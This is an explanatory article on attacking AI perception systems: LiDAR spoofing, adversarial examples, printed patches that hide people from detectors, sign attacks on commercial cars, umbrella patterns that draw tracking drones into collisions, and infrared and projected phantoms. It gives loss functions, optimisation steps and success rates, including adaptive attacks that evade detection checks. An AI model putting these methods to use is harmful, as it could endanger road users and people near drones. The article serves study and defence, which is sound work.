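# Electronic-warfare spoofing and sensor distortion against AI perception systems

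## How a machine sees and where an attacker can interfere

An AI perception system turns sensor signals into a description of a machine's surroundings. Signals from a sensor such as a camera or radar pass through signal processing and a neural network, which produce a list of objects with labels and positions, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead or a tank facing north. Self-driving cars, drones and military surveillance systems act on such lists. An adversary can falsify the list by changing the light, heat or radio energy that reaches the sensor, without breaking into the software. Armed forces have done this to radar since the Second World War and call it electronic warfare. Computer scientists came to the same problem through research on neural networks, when they found that trained networks produce wrong outputs for some inputs that people can hardly tell from ordinary ones.

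### From a pulse of light to a braking car

Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres in front of a car with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse scatters off the pedestrian, and a little of its light returns to the sensor about 133 billionths of a second after it left. The delay gives the distance and the angle of the laser gives the direction, which together locate one point in space. Pulses sent at many angles produce a cloud of points.

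A sensor processes the physical stimulus before any software runs. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 computer-security survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, divides a modern sensor into four parts. A transducer turns the stimulus into a weak electrical signal, conditioning circuits amplify, filter and digitise it, and a communication interface passes it on. A power supply provides electricity to the other three.

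*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the next steps in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The software uses a map to discard points that lie off the road. It sorts the remaining points, out to 60 metres, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points in it and the height of the tallest. A neural network takes this grid and estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, along with probabilities for classes such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian". Conventional code keeps the cells whose obstacle probability is above 0.5, groups them into clusters, drops the clusters with very low confidence and draws a box around each of the others. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a speed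 and a heading. The prediction and planning modules then work out where each object is going and whether to brake. A camera system works in much the same way but starts with an image instead of a point cloud.

Each module treats the previous module's output as correct (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), so an early error can carry through to the brakes. Often it doesn't, though. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers on autonomous vehicles and found that trackers absorb brief errors, so a pedestrian the detector misses for a single frame stays on the tracker's list. Later modules can also make an error worse. A phantom car at medium range may be too far away to trigger hard braking, but if it seems to move, the prediction module can extrapolate its path and predict a collision.

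### Three points of entry

The first place an attacker can interfere is the object or the scene. The attacker puts a sticker on a road sign or a reflector on a vehicle, and the sensor accurately records the altered scene. The second is the signal on its way to the sensor. The attacker sends laser pulses into a LiDAR or radio waves into a radar, which these sensors are designed to receive.

The third is the sensor's own electronics and processing, which respond to things they should ignore. Xiao and colleagues sort these unwanted responses into two groups. In an "out-of-range" response, the sensor receives the kind of energy it is built to measure, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a laser saturates a camera. In a "cross-field" response, it reacts to a different kind of energy, as when sound shakes the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor or a wire inside the device acts as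 an antenna. Digitising can also let in false signals. A converter that samples 1,000 times a second will record an input of 1,010 hertz as a slow wave of 10 hertz, because each sample catches the input slightly later in its cycle. Filters are meant to remove such inputs before they reach the converter, but real filters let some of a strong input through.

An adversary with access to the supply chain can build a weakness into the sensor itself. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes hidden analogue circuits that stay inactive until a particular external physical signal triggers them, and reports tests on 14 sensors that use six measuring principles.

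A sensor cannot simply reject false signals because, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains, there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. Encryption protects only the digital link between sensor and computer. *Sensor Security* (2022) similarly explains that light and sound in the environment carry no signature, so a genuine input and a fake one look alike. Sensors that send out their own pulses can partly protect themselves by varying the pulses unpredictably and discarding echoes that do not match, but cameras only receive light and have no comparable defense.

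### Deceiving an operator and deceiving a classifier

Electronic warfare is the effort to use radio, radar and related signals while denying their use to an enemy. Jamming floods a receiver with energy so that it cannot pick out the true signal. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it processes as genuine. A decoy is a physical object, such as an inflatable tank, that gives the sensor a real image or echo of something worthless. Electronic protection means the steps, such as changing frequency, that a force takes to keep its own sensors working despite this interference.

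*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, treats the radar contest of the Second World War as a precedent for AI. Each side kept defeating the other's equipment, and the advantage went to whoever noticed the failure and replaced the device sooner. They estimate that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice an attack on a model is unpredictable, because it depends on luck and on how often people spot-check the output.

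The parallel has limits. A radar operator brings outside knowledge to the screen and may well be suspicious of a lorry that jumps 200 metres in a second, so a false echo has to look plausible to a person. A classifier applies a fixed function set in training, and its label depends only on the numerical pattern in the input. A pattern that means nothing to a person can therefore change the label, and it can do so on every machine that runs the same model. False data can also enter the sensor without changing the label. Cao and colleagues fired laser pulses at a real LiDAR to draw a fake wall and other shapes, but Apollo's network did not detect any of them as obstacles. Their equipment covered only 8 degrees of the horizontal view, which they suspect was too narrow to depict something large and close.

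For radar images, Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubt that the difference matters much. An attacker whose transmitter can write false content anywhere in the image can fool both the analyst and the software, so they have no reason to use a pattern that fools only the software. This argument is persuasive as long as an analyst looks at the image. But in RAND's own scenario, people review only the objects that the software has flagged, so they never see a vehicle that the software misses.

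### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose x is the input (say, a list of pixel brightnesses), y is the correct label and J(x, y) is the loss, a number that training reduces and that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change d that makes J(x + d, y) as large as possible while keeping every element of d within a limit ε in magnitude. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture of a pedestrian with a picture of an empty road.

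A hypothetical classifier takes images of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the products and a constant. It labels the image "pedestrian" if the total is positive and "road" if it is negative. One picture of a pedestrian scores +2, which the usual logistic formula converts into 88 percent confidence.

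An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so ten thousand changes lower it by 5. The score drops to −3, and the classifier outputs "road" with 95 percent confidence. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

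In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. An attacker can therefore cause a larger shift in a larger input without changing any pixel by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. People could see the changes but could still read the digits.

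A deep network has no single list of weights, but an attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction, d = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), and fooled a range of networks. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier, but at best it partly explains why the attack also works on a deep network.

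Nobody can adjust 10,000 pixels one at a time outside the computer, but a sticker can make large changes to a few. If it covers 400 pixels of the invented classifier's image and shifts each by half the brightness range on average, in the right direction, the total moves by 400 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 10, which is more than enough. Such a sticker is a physical adversarial example, and it must also work under changes of light, distance and angle.

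### Two fields that met late

Research on sensor attacks and research on adversarial examples developed separately. Work on embedded devices came first, and *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) already cites sensor-spoofing papers from 2013 and 2015. Researchers in that field aimed to produce a false reading and seldom considered how a neural network would interpret it. Early researchers of adversarial examples altered image files without considering the sensor. Cao and colleagues combined the two approaches for LiDAR in 2019. After plain spoofing failed, they measured which false points their laser could place, then searched within those limits for an arrangement that the network would label as an obstacle. Standard optimisation succeeded in 30 percent of cases, and adding widely sampled starting positions raised this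 to about 75 percent. Xiao and colleagues still separate the two fields in their survey, excluding physical adversarial examples on the grounds that these exploit no weakness in the sensor.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Attacks on perception can cause different kinds of error. Misclassification gives a real object the wrong label; the attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and a phantom attack makes it report an object that is not there. Misclassification is often the least harmful of these for a car, which should brake for a pedestrian even if the label reads "cyclist", but misreading a stop sign could make the car fail to stop. RAND's analysts similarly describe camouflage and decoys as ways to force false negatives and false positives, and add that enough false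 positives would overwhelm the people who have to check them.

How much the attacker knows about the model also matters, though less than one might expect. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and typically trains a substitute, designs an attack against it and hopes the attack also works on the original. Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured the difference with a small image classifier that correctly classified 73 percent of clean pictures. The white-box attack cut this to 8 percent. An attacker who knew the training data and the network's design, but not its weights, cut it to 10 percent. An attacker with none of these cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore preserved ten percentage points of accuracy in this test, which was a toy problem in which the attacker could edit every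 pixel.

It is less clear whether that carries over to other sensors. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while most LiDAR and radar attacks assume inside knowledge. There are exceptions, such as the black-box LiDAR attack reported in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which had a mean success rate of 80 percent.

### Reading the percentages

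Researchers usually grade a detector by its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 percent. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true object closely enough and its label is right. Each class of object gets a score that combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), and mAP is the average of these scores. A fall in mAP means that the detector got worse, but researchers can't tell from mAP alone whether it missed objects, invented them or drew its boxes in the wrong place.

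Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker got the intended result, so it depends heavily on what counts as a trial. RAND's analysts consider a vehicle that tries to hide from a drone's video camera with an attack that succeeds in 99 percent of frames. The software would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. If an attack instead hid a pedestrian from a car's camera in 90 percent of frames, and frames were independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden for a full second of video (30 frames) only about 4 percent of the time. Frames are not independent, so the real figure could be much higher, and it cannot be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

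Range and angle matter just as much. The sticker that covered 400 pixels at 10 metres covers 16 at 50 metres, where it would move the invented classifier's total by 0.4, too little to overturn a score of +2. A slanted view also shrinks it. Phantoms, by contrast, are harder to create at close range. A false object has to appear close to the car to force an emergency stop, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that nearby objects return dense clouds of points, which are the hardest to forge. An attack can therefore have a high success rate at a distance where it does no harm.

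Published rates seldom come with all of this information. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, 15 of which included real-world tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tried 4 of them against a system that combines several sensors.

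## Printed patterns that fool camera detectors

A printed pattern is a cheap way to attack a camera, but the attacker controls only what is printed. The viewing angle, the distance, the light and the camera itself all alter the pattern before it reaches the neural network. Changes as small as those that fooled the invented pedestrian classifier in the previous section rarely work once printed. Attackers therefore test a pattern against many simulated views while designing it, and the result is usually large and easy to see.

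### What printing does to a small change

A square pattern looks narrower from the side, so its details land on different pixels from those the attacker planned for. From further away, several details fall within one pixel and the camera records their average, which turns a fine pattern grey. Sun and shadow brighten or darken the whole print. Printers cannot produce every colour a screen can, and their colours vary from one print to the next. The camera also adds random noise, which may well be stronger than the attacker's change.

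The attack on the invented classifier lowered the score from +2 to −3 by changing every pixel's value by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. A slight turn of the camera can ruin this attack by shifting the pattern one pixel to the left. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half of the changes now raise the score and half lower it. They almost cancel, so the score typically moves by only about 0.05 and the classifier still outputs "pedestrian".

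Real networks usually respond more smoothly to small shifts, but early experiments gave similar results. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, recount that printed adversarial images had fooled a classifier when researchers photographed them with a phone from roughly straight ahead. When other researchers varied the viewpoint, standard adversarial examples stopped working, which suggested that real systems might be safe.

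### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues answered this with a method they called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that makes the classifier assign a high probability to a label y* of the attacker's choice. Their method looks for an x′ that does so on average over many simulated views:

maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

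Here t is one simulated view, for example "turn the image by 12 degrees and darken it by a fifth", and T is the range of views from which the attacker draws t at random. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label for that view, and E is the average over all views. d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

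The attacker can't average over every possible view, so at each step they draw a small batch of views, compute the gradient for each and move x′ in the average direction. This requires a gradient through the transformation as well as the network. For a solid object, once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attacker only has to recompute the weights for each new pose.

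In the invented classifier, making the attack robust to shifts in position requires larger pixel changes. Suppose the attacker wants a pattern that works in the planned position and in all eight positions one pixel away. Each element of the pattern may now line up with any of nine weights, so the best choice is to follow their average, but the nine weights partly cancel. With the same limit of 0.01 per pixel, the pattern lowers the score by about 1.4 in every position, whereas the original attack lowered it by 5 in one position and hardly at all elsewhere. A drop of 1.4 is too small to overturn a score of +2, so the attacker would need to change each pixel by about 0.015. Athalye and colleagues also found, with a real network, that they generally had to make bigger changes to cover a wider range of views.

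Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a standard image classifier output "rifle". They designed the pattern using simulated views that included changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" 82 times, another wrong label 16 times and a correct label twice. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, it output "espresso" 59 times, another wrong label 31 times and a correct label 10 times. The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this was perhaps the first adversarial texture that kept working on a complex three-dimensional shape.

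### From a sticker to a person detector

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, confined the change to a sticker but let it take any colours, with no requirement that the change be small. They optimised the sticker over many scenes so that an attacker could place it anywhere without knowing the surroundings. When they put one of these stickers on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

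Printed patches can defeat object detectors as well as image classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so a patch only has to outweigh everything else in view. A detector reports each object separately, so a patch in one corner need not affect the detection of a pedestrian in another. But the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that could make a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch was placed. It cut the mean average precision (mAP) of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors that find every object in a single pass, from 65.70 percent to 0.02 percent.

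Early physical attacks on detectors focused on stop signs, which all look alike. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide people, who differ in build, clothing and posture. They wanted a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person could hold in front of the body. They attacked YOLOv2, which divides the image into a grid and makes several predictions in each cell. Each prediction has a box, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class.

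The patch starts as random pixels. The program first runs the detector on ordinary photographs of pedestrians to draw a box around each person. It pastes the current patch at a fixed place in each box, after rotating and resizing it at random, adding noise, and changing its brightness and contrast. It then runs the detector on the altered photographs and takes the highest objectness score. It works backwards from this score through the detector and the transformations to find how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the score. The program adjusts the patch, leaving the detector's weights unchanged, and repeats the process with new photographs and transformations.

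A patch that only lowered the objectness score might contain colours that no printer can produce, or fine speckle that a camera would blur away. Thys and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the quantity that the program minimises:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the objectness score, and α and β are weights that they set by trial. The non-printability score, L_nps, comes from earlier work on eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. It takes each pixel p of the patch, finds the nearest colour c in a set C of printable colours, and adds up the distances:

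L_nps = Σ_p min_{c∈C} |p − c|

The total variation, L_tv, compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

Each pixel adds √2, or about 1.41, to this sum in a black-and-white checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, but only about 0.014 in gentle shading that changes by 0.01 from pixel to pixel. The penalty therefore pushes the program towards broad, smooth areas of colour, which cameras capture more accurately from a distance.

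The best patch, which was designed to minimise the detector's objectness score, cut recall from 100 percent to 26.46 percent. The starting figure is 100 percent because Thys and colleagues took the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the truth. A patch of random noise cut recall to 87.14 percent, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small share of the effect. Minimising the "person" score instead cut recall only to 77.58 percent, and minimising the product of the two scores cut it to 39.31 percent. One patch made by minimising the product came to resemble a teddy bear, which was another of the detector's classes.

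All of these figures come from patches that the program pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They judged that it worked well as long as it was held in the right place, but they gave no success rate. They also found that their patches did not work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design.

### Attacking a model without having it

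The optimisation loop needs the detector's gradients, but makers of commercial products seldom publish their models. The attacker therefore has to design the pattern on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real detector. Using a substitute weakened the attack surprisingly little in the RAND experiment described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues ran on the standard image dataset CIFAR-10. The black-box attack left the classifier with 18 percent accuracy, compared with 8 percent for the white-box attack.

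In the intermediate cases, neither the training data nor the network design was clearly more useful to the attacker. An attacker who had the training data but guessed the wrong design, with 32 hidden layers instead of the target's 64, reduced the target's accuracy to 16 percent. One who knew the design but had to collect other data reduced it to 15 percent. Zhang and colleagues then blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, and the target's accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 18 to 20 percent.

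An attack on one network often transfers to another because networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. This overlap weakens as the data differ more, so an owner might keep spare models, each trained on a separate share of the data, and swap one in if they suspect theft. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three shares. Each spare had learned from less data and was easier to fool, with 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the black-box attack.

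They warn that the model and data were simple and results may vary from case to case, and advise the US Department of Defense to repeat the measurement on the models it actually uses. A printed patch must still work when seen through a camera, as well as on a different model. In RAND's own drone flights over a patched vehicle, the effect of the camera alone was enough to make the patch fail from higher up. Tests on commercial products have produced much lower transfer rates.

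### Road signs and commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands that sell well in the United States. They applied three published hiding attacks to two freely available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to produce six patterns for each type of sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs (one car did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The team tested each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, driving at 5 miles per hour in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

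Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, against an average of 51.6 percent in the black-box tests of the original publications. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, although its inventors had earlier fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model. The attack with the lowest, 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. On the original target models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

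Part of the explanation is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign with its position and deleted it only after passing that point.

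This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because one clear detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. Suppose the approach gives the car m separate chances to store the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. If the chances are independent, a hiding attack has to succeed at all of them and a phantom attack at only one:

hiding: f^m  phantom: 1 − (1 − f)^m

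With f at 50 percent and five chances, the hiding attack succeeds 3 percent of the time and the phantom attack 97 percent. Wang and colleagues use a fuller version in which f varies with distance and m depends on the car's speed. They applied it to printed stop-sign attacks they had measured outdoors at up to 30 metres. One white-box attack hid the sign in 88.9 percent of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1 percent between 15 and 20 metres. Its average over all distances was 47.5 percent, but its estimated success rate with memory was 5.2 percent. The assumption of independence probably makes these estimates too low for hiding attacks, since a pattern that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18.

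Memory alone cannot explain these results, though. The one car that showed no memory for signs resisted every pattern, while the car that missed the stop sign had a memory for stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable car may run an older model, or one that its maker tuned to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the system. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested one model from each of four of them.

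To see whether the attacks carry over to newer detectors, the team tested the printed stop signs on six other models: three Faster R-CNN variants, the more recent YOLOv8, and two detectors (DETR and YOLOS) built on transformers, a network design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. On average, the hiding attacks worked in 39.1 percent of frames, but the estimate fell to 12.6 percent with memory. The estimate for a phantom stop sign was much higher, at 64.2 percent with memory. The tests did not include vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in words, so these rates may not apply to them.

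### An umbrella that draws drones closer

A sign detector either detects a sign or misses it, but an error in a tracking drone also changes where the drone flies and therefore what its camera records next. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to draw drones towards the person they were following.

Such a drone carries a neural network that draws a box around its target in each frame. The drone keeps its distance by holding the box at its starting size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the target as moving away and flies the drone forward. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person.

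Simple camera geometry gives the distance at which the drone should stop. An object of height s at distance d appears in the image with a height proportional to s/d. Let the starting distance be d₀, let λ be the height of the umbrella divided by the height of the person, and let r be the height of the false box divided by that of the umbrella. The drone advances until the false box is as tall in the image as the person was at first, which happens at

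d = λ · r · d₀

If the umbrella is half as tall as the person and the box covers 40 percent of the umbrella's height, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 0.5 × 0.4 × 12 = 2.4 metres.

The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches and more of its detail becomes visible. A pattern made for one distance tends to hold the box on one fixed area, so the drone comes closer and then stops. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the whole approach during the optimisation, which produced nested shapes that draw the box onto ever smaller areas. They tested the patterns on trackers whose full model they had. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the box had regained its original size. With the nested patterns, made for two of the four trackers, the final distance was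 always under half a metre, close enough for a collision. No pattern made without the simulated approach achieved that on any tracker. They also report 100 percent success in bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this result means less because some trials began inside that range.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without any knowledge of their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are small drones that follow at about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre, which counted as a crash, in six flights, and the X1 did so in eight. The researchers suspect that these lighter models lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracking.

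Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern, which looks like a small standing human figure, was an earlier design made for a transformer-based tracker called MixFormer, without the simulated approach. Xie and colleagues had scored each pattern on the open trackers by how often it produced a small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. On trackers other than the one it was made for, the human-shaped design averaged 18.2 percent, the highest of any pattern. Patterns made with the simulated approach averaged 4.0 percent on other trackers and 53.6 percent on their own. The features that bring a drone all the way in seem to be specific to one model, while a small human figure may mislead any tracker that looks for people. The successful umbrella therefore works partly as a traditional decoy, by resembling a person. On the open trackers,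 a plain photograph of a person in place of the pattern averaged 36.0 percent, slightly more than the 33.9 percent for patterns made without the simulated approach. When both the person and the place were new, however, the photograph's score fell to 12.6 percent, while patterns made with the simulated approach still scored 34.0 percent.

Defences against patches give limited help here. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, mostly protect classifiers rather than trackers. Other defences check whether the tracker's output makes sense. PercepGuard, for example, raises an alarm when the shape and movement of the tracker's box over ten frames do not fit a pedestrian. In tests on recorded video, it raised an alarm for 60.7 percent of the basic attacks. Xie and colleagues then made an adaptive attack that kept the false box in human proportions, and the alarm rate fell to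 2.8 percent. A stricter check, VOGUES, compares the tracker with a separate person detector and an estimate of the person's posture. The adaptive attack triggered it 52.4 percent of the time, but an ordinary umbrella triggered it 66.3 percent of the time, so an operator could not rely on an alarm to indicate an attack.

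## Light, sound and interference aimed at cameras

An attacker can use light, sound or radio energy to change what a camera records without altering the object it is viewing. Some of these attacks are invisible to people, and the attacker can switch most of them on for one car and off for the next. A printed patch, by contrast, stays on the object, where people can see it and remove it.

### Blinding

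Each camera pixel collects light for a set exposure time and can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, extra light no longer changes its reading, and that part of the image turns white. The lens also scatters some of a strong beam, so the glare covers more of the image than the light source does. The camera may respond by shortening its exposure, but this darkens everything else. If the exposure falls to a tenth, the camera collects a tenth as much light from a pedestrian in the shade, who may then be indistinguishable from the sensor's noise.

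Blinding is a form of jamming, and it gives the attacker little control. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) points out that it disables the whole vision system and that the attacker has to keep the beam on a moving camera. A white image is also easy to recognise, so the car can warn the driver or stop safely, although stopping the car may be the attacker's goal. Cameras that combine long and short exposures keep more detail around a bright light, but a strong enough beam saturates even the shortest exposure. A second camera helps if the beam misses it, but it requires more hardware.

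### Projected phantoms

A projector or screen can instead show the camera something that looks like a real object. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tried this on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked. They also hid a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement, which made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road.

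According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news summary of the work, a phantom image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one lasting an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device. At 30 frames a second, that is about 13 and 4 frames. Phantoms this short could be especially effective against cars that remember signs, like most of those that Wang and colleagues tested. However, the experiments are from 2020, and newer cars may react differently.

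The simplest defence is to ignore an object until it has stayed in view for some time, but this also delays the response to real objects. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car would travel about 14 metres during a one-second wait before braking for a real pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues proposed checking each detected object's light, context, surface and depth instead. A pedestrian projected onto asphalt, for example, has the texture of asphalt and no depth. In their tests, the check caught 99.4 percent of phantoms without a false alarm, but a car would have to run this extra analysis on everything it detects.

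### Light that only the camera sees

People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but ordinary camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres. Thermal cameras, which record body heat, work at much longer wavelengths. The red, green and blue filters over a camera's pixels let some near-infrared through, so it appears in the image as a false colour, often purple or magenta. Most commercial cameras have another filter that blocks near-infrared. Some carmakers leave this filter out to improve vision at night. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) report in *Invisible Reflections* that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 has none.

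*I Can See the Light* (2021) described an attack that shone infrared lamps straight into the camera, creating fake objects or changing the apparent colour of traffic lights. The attacker had to keep the lamp trained on a moving car. Sato and colleagues avoided this by aiming an infrared laser at the road sign instead. The beam spreads very little, so the laser could stand up to 25 metres from the sign. In outdoor tests, the spot covered only 7 to 17 percent of the sign. The attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time indoors and at least 80.5 percent outdoors, with the car moving at up to 13 kilometres per hour. It was untargeted, meaning the attacker could choose the position, size and strength of the spot but not which wrong label the classifier would output.

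Zimmer and colleagues wanted to choose the label. They placed a transparent film with a printed pattern in front of an infrared lamp, so that the lamp projected the pattern onto the sign. They model the effect on each pixel as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

where VIS_c is the pixel's value in colour channel c (red, green or blue) under ordinary light, VIS_r is its red value, and ρ_c measures how much the infrared adds. Suppose a white part of the sign has the value 120 in all three channels, and ρ is 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue. The values become 180, 144 and 156, and the camera records pink. Where the film blocks the lamp, the sign keeps its normal colour. The attacker therefore controls a pattern of normal squares on a pink background, drawn on a grid of 16 by 16.

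To choose the squares, the attacker needs only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. A program starts with a random set, swaps some squares for others and keeps each swap that lowers

L = max_{i≠t} f_i − f_t

Here f_t is the probability of the target label, and the first term is the probability of the most likely other label. If the target label has a probability of 30 percent and the other label 55 percent, L is 0.25. The attack works once L falls below zero. For the physical tests, the program averaged L over simulated changes in distance, angle, brightness and alignment. This is expectation over transformation, the same method that produced the 3D-printed turtle.

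The targets were freely available models: two small classifiers, one trained on German signs and one on American signs, and the detectors YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. In the main physical tests, the lamp stood 2 metres from the sign and the camera 4 metres down the road (7 metres for the hiding attack). The team made ten patterns for each kind of error. They also drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away.

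| Intended error | Indoors | Outdoors | Driving at 10 km/h | Driving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

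The stationary figures are percentages of patterns, so 80 percent means eight out of ten, while the driving figures are percentages of video frames. Success averaged more than 90 percent at almost all camera positions between 4 and 9 metres from the sign. A second type of camera gave nine successes out of ten.

These are high rates for targeted attacks, but the lighting was dim for outdoors. The signs received about 1,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), and the patterns stayed clearly visible only up to about 1,100 lux. Direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux. Brighter surroundings reduce ρ because the lamp adds a smaller share of the total light. In simulations with the German signs below 2,000 lux, the attack changed one speed limit into another in more than 90 percent of cases and a stop sign into a speed limit in about 70 percent. Success fell steeply in brighter light,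 so the attack suits dusk, night, garages and very dark days. Car headlights made no significant difference.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial car. Patterns made for the small German classifier fooled three larger ones about 63 percent of the time, and Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore would not need access to the car's own classifier. But they tested this transfer only in simulation, at 10 lux, and counted any wrong label as a success. Getting another classifier to output one particular wrong label is usually harder. The printed attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars mostly failed.

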